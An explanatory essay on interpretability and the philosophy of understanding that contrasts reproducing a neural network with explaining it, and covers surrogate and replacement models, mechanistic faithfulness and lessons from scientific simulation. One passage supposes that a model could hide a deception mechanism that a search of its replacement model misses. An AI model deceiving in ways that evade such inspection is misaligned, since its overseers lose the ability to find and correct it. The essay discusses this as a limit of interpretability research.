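# Understanding a neural network's behaviour versus reproducing it

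## Copying a network's behaviour and explaining it

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the program does its task well, such as naming what is in a photograph or continuing a piece of text. Anyone who copies the file of finished weights has a second network that reproduces the first one's behaviour perfectly, giving the same output for every possible input. But they know no more than before about how the network tells a cat from a dog.

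Interpretability research tries to supply the explanation that a copy leaves out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the effort to find out what models (trained networks) learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. The mechanistic branch of the field looks for internal causes by studying which parts of the network interact, and how, to produce a given output. A large network is too big for anyone to take in directly, so researchers often build and study a *stand-in* that behaves like it. This might be a simpler program, a fragment of the network, or a rebuilt version whose parts are easier to interpret. What they find in the stand-in may not be true of the network, and it is often hard to check.

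### Weights, activations and training

A network small enough to read shows what the parts are. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses one that computes the absolute value of a number, which is the number without its minus sign:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each of the two terms is an artificial neuron, which multiplies the input by a weight (1 for the first neuron, −1 for the second) and applies ReLU to the result. The output is the sum of the two results. For an input of 3, the neurons take the values 3 and 0, so the output is 3. For an input of −3, they take the values 0 and 3, so the output is also 3. These values are the network's *activations*, and they change with the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training.

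Larger networks arrange their neurons in *layers*, with each layer's activations serving as the next layer's input. A common building block computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the list of incoming activations, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are further trained numbers, and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU. The arithmetic is that of the two-neuron network with thousands of neurons in place of two. Language models stack dozens of these blocks and put between them other components, called attention heads, that carry information from one word of the text to another.

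Training usually starts from random weights. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The *training distribution* is the range of inputs that the examples come from and how often each kind appears. Training corrects errors only on inputs from this distribution. A network that learned absolute values from positive numbers alone could return its input unchanged and make no errors in training. So, as Barez and colleagues put it, developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, writing on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, compare models to living organisms because their mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them.

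### Full access without understanding

Researchers have better access to an artificial network than biologists have to a brain, though. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies networks, lists the advantages. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, and the neurons don't change between studies. They can inspect every connection and its strength. They can also perform an *intervention*, which means switching a neuron off or setting it to a chosen value and observing the effects downstream. Different laboratories can study the same network, whereas neuroscientists have to study different brains of one species. For example, people who work on InceptionV1, an image classifier, all know that the neuron labelled 4c:447 detects cars. The philosophers Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*,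 add that researchers also have the learning algorithm and the training data, and can carry out any experiment they can think of as precisely as they like.

A neural network is already a piece of mathematics, so a model of it is the same kind of thing as the original and can match it number for number, unlike a meteorologist's model of a storm.

Researchers can build a neural network without understanding how it produces its behaviour. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that practitioners understand this code. After training, they also have the millions of weights and every elementary operation, which is in one sense a complete description. Yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to say how such a network classifies an image or picks a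 move in the board game Go.

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers a hypothetical case in which researchers know every connection in an artificial network, the dynamics of every neuron and the network's entire training history. Following a guideline of the physicist Richard Feynman, it asks whether they could say anything about the network's behaviour without simulating it in detail. Having a copy of the network's file is not enough to do this. The copy can answer any *counterfactual question*, a question about what the network would do if some stated thing were different, but it answers them one at a time and only when somebody runs it.

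Lillicrap and Kording think a reproduction of a network must also be compact to count as an explanation. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such rules for Go, and any short list leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording expect capable networks to be more like Go because these networks have to store so much detail about the world, such as the fact that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by clowns. Compressing a network also doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. Engineers have shrunk image classifiers towards 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the results still make no sense to a human reader. Lillicrap and Kording advise studying how networks learn, since the learning rules are short, and expecting much less from the trained weights.

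Some parts of some networks now seem possible to explain. Kästner and Crook describe a study, published in the online journal *Distill*, of a group of neurons in InceptionV1 that detects curves. The group spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights, and the team could explain what it does in a few sentences. Filters for small stripes and edges feed into detectors for lines, which combine into detectors for curves. One team member then followed this account to set the weights of a fresh network by hand, and the result responded to test images much as the original had. This was also a reproduction, but its weights were derived from the explanation.

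This example covers one task in the first few layers of one image classifier, and Barez and colleagues say that present methods explain only a fraction of what models do. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) takes a middle position that seems sensible. A satisfying description of a given network is not guaranteed to exist, but it is reasonable to expect one shorter than the full list of weights and activations. Philosophers of science require more than brevity for understanding, though a description that nobody can hold in mind would fail most of their tests.

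### Four kinds of stand-in

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model fitted to the original's outputs so that people can understand it. For example, a customer might look over a bank's past loan decisions and conclude that it refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income. That rule is a surrogate model of the bank's decisions. LIME, a popular method that Kästner and Crook discuss, builds a surrogate for one classification at a time. It fits a weighted sum of the input's features, and the sizes of the weights show which features mattered most.

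A *behavioural clone* is a model trained to give the same outputs as the original. It may work differently inside, and it doesn't have to be understandable to people. Scientists train clones of slow simulations to save time, and *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) notes that a black box is good enough for this purpose if it reproduces the original's predictions with far less computation. Physicists call these clones surrogates.

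A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. On a bicycle, the circuit for stopping includes the lever, cable and brake pads, but not the saddle. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a circuit. Researchers often test a circuit by replacing the activations everywhere else in the network and checking whether the outputs for the task stay the same.

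A *replacement model* is the original network with some of its parts swapped for ones that are easier to understand and are trained to imitate the originals. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did this for two language models in *Circuit Tracing*. Only a few of the units in the new parts are active at any one time, and many of the units respond to something a person can recognise.

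The usual first check on any of these is *fidelity*: how closely the stand-in's outputs match the original's on a stated set of inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts the idea in a general form. It treats an explanation $e$ as a device for answering questions about the network, and scores it by its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\,\big]$$

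Here $q$ is a question, such as what the output will be for a certain input. The original network's answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the stand-in's answer is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the gap between them. The symbol $\mu$ specifies which questions count and how often, and the measured error can depend heavily on it. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged has zero error as a stand-in for the absolute-value network if $\mu$ includes only positive numbers, but it is wrong on every negative number.

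*Mechanistic faithfulness* is a different property: whether the stand-in reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. Olah compares the matter to sorting, where many different procedures turn a jumbled list into the same ordered one. The absolute-value network allows an even smaller example, because another network computes the same function with a single neuron:

$$y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$$

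The one-neuron network also turns 3 into 3 and −3 into 3. It matches the two-neuron network on every input, so its fidelity is perfect, but it computes the output differently, by doubling the positive part of the input and subtracting the input. An intervention can show this difference, because both networks contain a neuron whose activation is $\text{ReLU}(x)$. If we set that neuron to zero and input 3, the two-neuron network outputs 0 and the one-neuron network outputs −3.

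Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness in essentially this way, by perturbing the replacement model and the original and comparing how they respond. They can add corrections that make the outputs match exactly on any single prompt, but they warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. The error formula can cover such tests if the questions in $\mu$ include questions about interventions on internal states. A score that covers only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two absolute-value networks.

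### From the stand-in to the original

Claims that rest on a stand-in tend to have the same form, even when nobody writes it out:

1. The stand-in behaves like the original.
2. The stand-in works by mechanism M, or has goal G.
3. Therefore the original works by mechanism M, or has goal G.

The third line does not follow from the first two. Let the one-neuron network be the stand-in and the two-neuron network the original. If M is "doubles the positive part and subtracts the input", lines 1 and 2 are true but line 3 is false. The version about goals can fail in the same way. An actor who copies a doctor's bedside manner exactly wants to give a good performance, but it doesn't follow that the doctor wants to give one.

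This argument can still be a good one without being proof, but it needs evidence against the rival mechanisms. Olah gives the example of two sorting procedures that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, and would therefore probably have to be the same procedure. Outputs can also help. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that success at a task does not show how a model performs it, since many algorithms would succeed, but they object to dismissing behaviour as evidence. Careful study of edge cases and failures can reveal signs that one algorithm leaves and another does not. For example, insertion sort and selection sort return identical lists, but insertion sort needs far fewer comparisons than usual when the list is already nearly in order, while selection sort needs the same number as always.

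Without such evidence, the step to line 3 is unwarranted and may attribute to the original network a feature that only the stand-in has. We can call this mistake the *map-territory error*, after Alfred Korzybski's remark that the map is not the territory. Someone who sees a motorway printed in blue on a map and expects blue tarmac has made the error in its simplest form. The error can arise with networks too, since Olah found that a readable part trained to imitate the absolute-value network can memorise an often-repeated input that the network itself treats like any other.

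The error can also arise when a search finds nothing. Suppose a safety team searches a replacement model for a mechanism of deception and finds none. Barez and colleagues point out that the team can conclude only that it did not find one in the replacement model. The original model could produce the same outputs through a different mechanism, which could involve deception.

A file copy avoids these problems, because whatever happens in the copy also happens in the original. But its owner has nothing to write in line 2. Jorge Luis Borges imagined an empire that made a map as large as itself, which later generations found useless. People can read the other stand-ins because they are shorter or sparser than the original, or leave most of it out, but each of these differences might introduce a feature that the original doesn't have.

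*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) borrows from constructive empiricism, a philosophical view on which a scientific theory has to fit everything observable but need not be true about what lies behind it. On these terms, a surrogate model must reproduce the black box's behaviour on every available observation, but its makers do not claim that it shows the real reasoning inside. This position is consistent and sufficient for many purposes. However, it offers no guarantee about behaviour that nobody has observed yet, which is often the behaviour people are worried about. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this. Researchers explained it by looking inside the network, where they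 found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

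## What it takes to understand why something happens

The researchers who traced CLIP's mistake about the apple to particular neurons came to understand why the mistake happened. Philosophers call this *explanatory understanding*, or understanding-why, and distinguish it from *objectual understanding*, which is a grasp of a whole subject. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning* gives knowing why a thunderstorm broke out in one place as an example of explanatory understanding, and a grasp of climate change as an example of objectual understanding.

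Knowing how to operate something is also different from understanding why it behaves as it does. De Jong and De Haro (2025) point out in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* that a taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not well enough to deal with a breakdown. Similarly, the owner of a shipyard may know what the ships can do but be unable to sail one. De Jong and De Haro treat operating a device, designing one and finding new uses for one as separate abilities, each with its own set of what-if questions. Somebody who has learned which prompts get good essays out of a chatbot is in the same position as the taxi driver. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that such functional understanding falls well short of what people want from explanations of AI systems. Claims about a network's mechanisms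 or goals answer why-questions, and skill at using the network is weak evidence for them.

### What a person has to be able to do

The two-neuron absolute-value network is small enough that we can fully explain why it outputs 3 when the input is −3. In the first neuron, ReLU turns −3 into 0. The second neuron flips the sign of the input, giving 3, and the network adds the two results. Philosophers disagree about what a person must be able to do with this explanation to understand why the output is 3.

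According to the philosopher James Woodward, an explanation tells us what would have happened if things had been different. If the second neuron's weight had been −2, the output would have been 6. Switching off the first neuron would have changed nothing, and switching off the second would have given 0. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, uses Woodward's idea as a rough measure of understanding. The more of these what-if questions a person can answer, and the more varied the questions are, the deeper the person's understanding. People can also show understanding by controlling or predicting a thing, but Ylikoski thinks scientists must also state the principles behind their answers.

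Henk de Regt cares more about whether people can see what follows from a theory. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, restates his two criteria. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that fits the data, does not contradict itself and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms "without performing exact calculations". For example, anyone who has followed the formula for the two-neuron network can see, without doing any sums, that the output is never negative and that opposite inputs give the same output.

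In his book, De Regt checks his account against nearly three centuries of physics. According to the review *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, being able to picture a theory and having a mechanism have each made theories intelligible in some periods but not in all. So a theory can be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another.

Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa start from the explanation instead. In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) argues that a person understands why something happens if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. Some creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow every part of this story and find that it makes sense, but they don't understand how the canyon formed, because the story is wrong. To grasp a correct explanation,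 a person has to grasp both that its statements are true and how they together explain the result.

Khalifa's view is similar, except that he thinks knowing the explanation is enough, while Strevens thinks grasping it requires more than knowing it. Whether understanding-why reduces to knowledge is still one of the most debated questions in this area, according to *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* (Morita, 2024).

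According to Alison Hills, understanding why something happens requires a true belief about what explains it, plus six abilities that Beisbart lists. Someone who understands the network's output can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can work out the output from the weights and, given the output, describe the steps that led to it. They can also do both for similar cases. Told that the second weight is −2, they can conclude that the output is 6, and told that the output is 6, they can suggest what might be different about the second neuron.

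### A lookup table, an oracle and a reciter

Suppose three people are asked why a large network gave a certain output. The first has a lookup table with the network's output for every possible input. The second can consult an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment on the network, including interventions on its internal states. The third has memorised a correct explanation but can't use it to work anything out. Do any of them understand why the network gave that output?

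| Account | Lookup table | Oracle | Reciter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward | Partly: answers about inputs only | Yes, if correct answers are enough | No: cannot answer new questions |
| de Regt | No: there is no theory | No: there is no theory to reason with | No: cannot see the consequences |
| Khalifa | No: there is no explanation to know | No: there is no explanation to know | Yes, if reciting it reflects knowledge |
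| Strevens | No: there is no explanation to grasp | No: there is no explanation to grasp | No: knows it but does not grasp it |
| Hills | No: cannot give an explanation | No: cannot give an explanation | No: lacks most of the abilities |

Most of these verdicts are inferences from the accounts, and the philosophers themselves might want to qualify them.

The lookup table is only possible in principle. A network that classifies black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{236}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone who had the table could say what the output would have been for any other image. These are correct answers to counterfactual questions, so Woodward has to give that person some credit. But they couldn't say what would have happened if a certain neuron had been off, because different networks can share the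 same table, as the one-neuron and two-neuron networks for absolute values do.

This case is a problem for the way Barman and colleagues propose to grade understanding. They would ask people and machines what-questions (such as "what is the charge of the electron?"), why-questions and what-if questions, in ascending order. They hold that anyone who can answer the what-if questions should be able to answer the why-questions too. The owner of the table can answer any number of what-if questions about inputs but cannot answer why-questions. Barman and colleagues could reply that they require a broad range of relevant questions, and that questions about inputs alone are too narrow.

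That reply doesn't work against the oracle, because its user can find the answer to every what-if question, including those about the inside of the network. If understanding depended only on how many such questions a person could answer correctly, the oracle's user would understand the network completely. Ylikoski can resist this conclusion, because the user cannot state the principles behind the answers. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) consider an oracle for the whole of science and conclude that it would not satisfy scientists. Following de Regt and his collaborator Dennis Dieks, they say that scientists would also want to grasp how the predictions come about and to develop a feeling for what follows in particular situations. They would say the same about finding the best battery material ever if chemists could not use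 the principle behind it elsewhere without more computation.

*Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding*, from the Psychology of Technology Institute, reports the physicist David Deutsch's argument that even with an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment, we would still need to know which experiments to ask about. He was answering the view that scientific theories would then be useful only for entertainment, which would make wanting more than predictions a matter of taste. His answer seems right, and it applies to networks because a copy of a network is already an oracle of this kind. If the network behaves badly only when the input contains a certain phrase, the owner of the copy can confirm this in seconds, but first they have to think of the phrase.

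Beisbart describes an ensemble of 32 neural networks that a team trained in 2021 to predict four variables across the globe, using almost no scientific knowledge of the weather. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and later networks have done better than conventional models. Beisbart says that scientists could understand from such a network why it rained on a particular day only if it contained an explanation that they accepted with good reason and could use. Usually they don't know whether it contains one. They can still use its predictions as clues in a longer investigation, and Beisbart is willing to call this a contribution to understanding.

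Strevens describes a case similar to the reciter. Suppose Newton's theory of gravity is correct, and someone knows its laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. This person knows all the statements in a correct explanation and knows that they are related in the right way. But they can't see how Kepler's laws follow from Newton's, or they have only a vague idea of what Newton's second law means. Strevens says they don't understand Kepler's laws.

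Khalifa would find this harder to say, since most people would accept that a reliable physicist can pass on knowledge. He could require scientific knowledge, which takes more than trust in a teacher. But it seems possible to examine the evidence for an explanation carefully and still not see how the explanation works. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) tried to say what someone who only recites an explanation is missing. On his account, a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. Someone who recites that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors would grasp this only to the extent that they could recognise a curve detector.

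The opposite of the reciter is someone who can use an explanation but can't put it into words. Peter Lipton imagined a person who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and sees why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but can convey this to others only by demonstrating it. Strevens accepts that this person grasps an explanation. Hills, who requires an explanation in the person's own words, would credit the person with less understanding. Ylikoski would call the understanding tacit and say that science needs more.

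Strevens also objects to the demand, which he finds in de Regt and Dieks, that people be able to construct an explanation from its parts. Many people understand the tides but couldn't put together an account of them from gravitational physics. This is a good objection to requiring originality, but it doesn't show that someone who can only recite an explanation understands why something happens. Strevens still requires a person to see how the tides follow once somebody has laid out the explanation.

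### Feeling that one understands

The reciter might be quite sure that they understand Kepler's laws. Trout (2002) notes in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that both scientists and laypeople treat this feeling as a cue that an explanation is correct. Carl Hempel, who did much of the early work on scientific explanation, thought that understanding was merely a psychological by-product and that philosophers of science could ignore it. Ylikoski distinguishes understanding, which is an ability, from the feeling of understanding, which is a rough gauge of that ability. People use the feeling to judge when they can stop looking for more information. This is useful, since nobody has time to find out how everything works, but the feeling can be wrong.

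The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how wrong people can be about how well they understand things. As Ylikoski describes the experiments, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale for rating their knowledge of how things work. They rated their knowledge of a large set of devices and systems, and then had to explain in detail how these worked. They rated their initial knowledge again after each explanation, once more after trying to answer questions that experts consider central to understanding the system, and a last time after seeing a concise expert explanation.

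Ratings fell sharply at each step, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories fairly accurately, so the illusion does not seem to be ordinary overconfidence.

Keil suggests several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand things. They may mistake what they can see by looking at an object for something they know from memory. They may also understand what a part does and assume that they understand the levels below it. For example, someone who can say what a car's brakes do may feel that they know about brake lines and brake pads too. And people rarely have to explain anything in full, so they don't find out that they can't. Interpretability researchers seem particularly exposed to the first two causes, because they can inspect every weight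 whenever they like, and a label such as "car detector" describes what a neuron does but not how it does it.

Ylikoski argues that scientists are also prone to the illusion. Participants in the experiments eventually had an expert's answer to compare with their own, but scientists working on an open problem don't. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for explanations, which are often left vague or implicit in the discussion section. Scientists also rely on colleagues in other specialities whose understanding they can't judge, and who have reasons to overstate it. They often choose theories for what those theories might explain in future, which is even harder to assess. Ylikoski had no experiments on scientists to support these claims and presents them as hypotheses to be tested. They are plausible enough that a researcher's confidence in an explanation of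 a network is poor evidence that the explanation is good.

One source of error he lists also applies to replacement models. Scientists work hard to learn a theory and its mathematics, and often they can study the phenomenon only through the theory, so they may mistake their understanding of the theory for an understanding of the phenomenon. Someone who has spent months learning to read a replacement model could make the same map-territory error and feel that they had gained insight into the original network.

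Ylikoski's remedy is to make explanations more explicit so that other people can criticise them. He recommends trying to write an explanation as a deductive argument, which exposes missing assumptions but won't catch vague filler terms or circular reasoning. He also recommends stating the contrast the explanation is meant to account for. "Why did CLIP output 'phone' rather than 'apple'?" is a better question than "Why did CLIP output 'phone'?", because two explanations that appear to compete may address different contrasts.

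### Three criteria for explanations of networks

People's confidence that they understand a network is a poor guide to whether they do, so an explanation of the network needs tests that others can check. The accounts of understanding suggest three criteria, though some people dispute each one.

One criterion is the range of counterfactual questions a person can answer using the explanation. The lookup table example shows that this range has to include questions about internal states as well as inputs. It should also include questions about inputs unlike those researchers used to find the explanation. This would be the main criterion for Woodward and Ylikoski, and Barman and colleagues put it at the top of their scale. Hills requires a person to answer questions only about similar cases. Strevens and Khalifa would reject the criterion as a requirement, because on their accounts a person who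 grasps or knows one correct explanation already understands the event. Strevens has a separate term, understanding *with* a theory, for the ability to explain many things using that theory.

Another criterion is getting the steps that led to the result right. In Lipton's example, two boxers, Malloy and Wilson, agree that Malloy will go down in the tenth round. In the fifth, Wilson knocks him out with a lucky punch. A spectator who knows only about the deal correctly predicts that Wilson will win, and can correctly say that he would still have won if the punch had missed. Lipton thinks this spectator understands why Wilson won, but Strevens says they have the wrong explanation. Strevens seems right if the question is how the result came about. Similarly, a stand-in for a network can give the correct outputs through a mechanism that played no part in producing the network's own.

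Khalifa and Hills would also insist on correctness. Strevens does too, though he accepts deliberate simplifications as long as what they imply about the important causes is true. De Regt considers understanding a skill, and he argues in *Scientific understanding truth or dare* that it requires a theory to be intelligible but not true. He would therefore reject this criterion and ask only that the explanation fit the observations. Páez would drop it because he thinks nobody can trace an opaque network's failures to particular causal paths inside it. Researchers have since done this for some failures, including CLIP's, so the criterion can sometimes be met. Woodward might regard it as part of the first criterion, since anybody who is wrong about the steps will give wrong answers about some interventions.

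The last criterion is that a person can grasp the explanation. A practical check is de Regt's test of whether someone who has studied the explanation can say roughly what the network will do in a new case before running it. Brevity often helps, and *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats Wilkenfeld's view that understanding is compression as a complement to de Regt's. Strevens and Hills would accept the criterion in some form. Khalifa would see no need for any grasp beyond knowledge of the explanation, and a measure that only counts correct answers doesn't test for it. Barman and colleagues would object to the word "person", because they think a machine with the right abilities understands as well. They may be right, but if a machine had an explanation of a network that no human could follow, the people who relied on the machine would be in the same position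 as the oracle's user.

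## What simulations and behavioural clones can show

Scientists used computer simulations that they couldn't follow step by step long before large neural networks existed. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists took up simulation just after the Second World War, and philosophers have argued for decades about what people can learn from it. Much of that argument also applies to behavioural clones, because they may be just as hard to follow.

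### Simulation and epistemic opacity

Stephan Hartmann broadly defines a simulation as "a process that imitates one process by another process". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives both this definition and a stricter one by Paul Humphreys. In what Humphreys calls a *core simulation*, a computer works through a series of steps and produces solutions to a model that correctly represents some object or behaviour. If the model also correctly represents the structure of the underlying system, the computer is simulating that system as well as its behaviour. By this standard, the one-neuron network from earlier simulates the two-neuron network's behaviour but not the network itself.

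Conventional simulations usually start from theory. A weather simulation solves equations for moving air, and its variables stand for temperature, pressure and wind, which gives some reason in advance to expect its parts to correspond to parts of the atmosphere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people often turn to machine learning when they don't know the causal relationships. A behavioural clone learns from the original's outputs, which gives no similar reason to expect its parts to match the original's.

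Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it is unclear which elements are relevant. If they are large steps, such as the state of the simulated climate at a given time, a scientist can know them all, and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it's doubtful that each one matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek suggest calling a simulation opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand, but that would also make a computer's sum of a billion numbers opaque, even though everyone understands why the total comes out as it does. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

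### Learning from a simulation

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz imagined a perfect numerical simulation of a hurricane and pointed out that people could still ask why the hurricane formed. They could correctly answer that the laws of physics required it, given the earlier conditions, but they knew that before they ran the program. Parker, in *Simulation and Understanding in the Study of Weather and Climate*, quotes this remark to illustrate that atmospheric scientists usually want a causal story and regard a bare derivation from laws as an inferior explanation.

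Kuorikoski (2009), in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that people misjudge simulations because they confuse the sense of understanding with actual understanding. A simulated storm can easily produce that sense, because it looks familiar on screen, the user can change the conditions and watch what happens, and the programmer knows every rule in the code. Yet there may still be nobody who can explain why the storm changed direction. Kuorikoski would therefore replace appeals to the feeling with explicit criteria for what is relevant to an explanation. This seems right, and it matters more when the simulation is itself hard to understand, because scientists may have replaced one thing they can't explain with another.

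Johannes Lenhard rates simulations more highly. His main example in *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2005) is a simulation published in 1990 by the physicist Uzi Landman and his team. They moved a simulated nickel tip towards a sheet of gold and saw gold atoms jump across to it. When they pulled the tip away, a wire of gold a few atoms thick formed behind it. This amazed them, though the program contained only well-known physical laws. Microscopy confirmed the prediction some years later, but it remained unclear how the laws produced the wire.

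Lenhard thinks such simulations can still give a *pragmatic understanding*, which is the ability to control a phenomenon. In another of Landman's simulations, lubricant molecules trapped in a tiny gap between two sliding surfaces formed ordered layers, which increased the friction. Landman's team found that making the gap oscillate broke up the layers and reduced the friction. A researcher who varies a simulation in this way can develop a feeling for what it will do without being able to follow how it does it. Lenhard grants that some people will say this isn't understanding in the strict sense.

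The disagreement with Kuorikoski is smaller than it looks. If Landman can predict how the lubricant will respond to a new kind of movement before running the program, he has more than a feeling of understanding. If he has to run the program every time, he is like the oracle's user. Stuart adds in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that pragmatic understanding requires skills that a person is responsible for having, which would exclude someone who merely owns a program that gives the answers. Any control Landman had was over simulated gold until the microscopes confirmed that real gold behaved the same way.

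Parker shows how climate and weather scientists use simulations without taking them for the real thing. Sometimes they treat a simulation's output as surrogate data. Supercells, for example, are violent rotating thunderstorms, and taking measurements inside one is dangerous and difficult. In the early 1980s, scientists began to simulate them in detail, which gave values for every variable in the model at every grid point and time step. They used these values to develop an explanation of why supercells tend to drift to the right of the surrounding wind, and they began to doubt some older ideas. A 1987 review warned that researchers still had to test some of the proposed mechanisms against future observations.

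Scientists also experiment on the models themselves, including families of related models that range from simple to complex. They may try to explain a jet stream that exists only in the simulation, but Parker says they generally do this to understand real weather.

### How-possibly and how-actually

A slide rule multiplies with two sticks. The distance from 1 to any number on each stick is proportional to the number's logarithm, so placing one distance after another adds the logarithms:

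$$\log 2 + \log 3 = \log 6$$

To multiply 2 by 3, we slide the 1 on the second stick next to the 2 on the first, find the 3 on the second stick and read off the 6 beside it. Craver points out in *When mechanistic models explain* that the sticks simulate human skill at multiplication but that most people don't multiply this way.

Craver uses such cases to separate several kinds of model. A *phenomenal model* reproduces a pattern without describing what produces it. Ptolemy's circles, for example, predicted where planets would appear. A *how-possibly explanation* describes parts and activities that could produce the behaviour, but there is little evidence that these parts exist. A *how-actually explanation* describes the parts, activities and organisation that actually produce it. *How-plausibly explanations* fall between these two and fit what is known about the parts. According to Parker,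 scientists generally treat explanations from weather simulations as how-possibly or how-plausibly until they have investigated further.

Matching the data very well does not move a model up this scale. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. The equations drew on laws of physics and chemistry, and people could use them to derive electrical features of many kinds of neuron in many species. But Hodgkin and Huxley insisted they had not explained the pulse, and Craver agrees. Researchers explained it gradually, as they discovered the details of the mechanism.

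The reasoning behind these verdicts can be set out in steps:

1. A model matches a system's behaviour if each of the system's inputs leads to the corresponding output in the model.
2. A mechanism is the set of organised parts and activities that turns the inputs into the outputs.
3. More than one mechanism can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, as slide rules and mental arithmetic do.
4. If two mechanisms give the same outputs, a comparison of outputs has the same result whichever of them the system uses.
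5. So a match in behaviour does not establish which mechanism the system uses.

Premise 4 is less convincing when we compare more of the behaviour. Craver lets the inputs include conditions such as fatigue, and the outputs include by-products such as heat. Suppose we also record how long each multiplication takes and what mistakes occur. A slide rule takes about as long for 2.31 × 4.87 as for 2 × 3, and its user makes small errors in reading the scale. A person doing mental arithmetic takes much longer over the harder multiplication and might forget to carry a digit. We can use such details to tell rival mechanisms apart, as we did with the number of comparisons for the two sorting procedures.

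Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, apply Craver's distinction to social simulations that use language models to represent people. A simulation that produces a familiar social pattern shows one way the pattern could arise. They object that researchers then use these simulations to test interventions, as if the mechanisms were plausible. Their claim that phenomenal models cannot be used for counterfactual questions at all seems too strong, since Craver allows that such models can answer some of them. But the answers need checking, particularly for interventions that nobody has tried.

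### More detail and better predictions

*Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a sufficiently detailed simulation must get the mechanism right, using two models of cell division in frog embryos. Both produce a cycle that repeats about every 40 minutes. The detailed model has 13 adjustable numbers, including the rates at which the cell makes and destroys a key protein. The simple model has only 3, because it replaces part of the chemistry with a single curve measured in experiments.

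Gelens and colleagues then asked which pairs of rates for making and destroying the protein were compatible with the 40-minute cycle. About 85% of the pairs they scanned were compatible in the detailed model, because changes to the other 11 numbers could compensate, compared with only about 2% in the simple model. So researchers learn almost nothing about the two rates when the detailed model reproduces the cycle. Fitting the detailed model to the measured curve as well would not solve this problem, since many combinations of the 11 numbers would produce that curve.

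This insensitivity makes the detailed model's predictions more reliable, because nobody has to measure most of the numbers accurately, but it also makes a successful prediction poor evidence about the mechanism. Gelens and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse in whole-cell simulations, which track thousands of kinds of molecule through a complete cycle. They still value these simulations for revealing gaps and inconsistencies in the measurements. To get explanations from the simulations, they recommend removing components one at a time to see which are necessary, and mapping the conditions under which the behaviour changes. They think researchers haven't done this yet.

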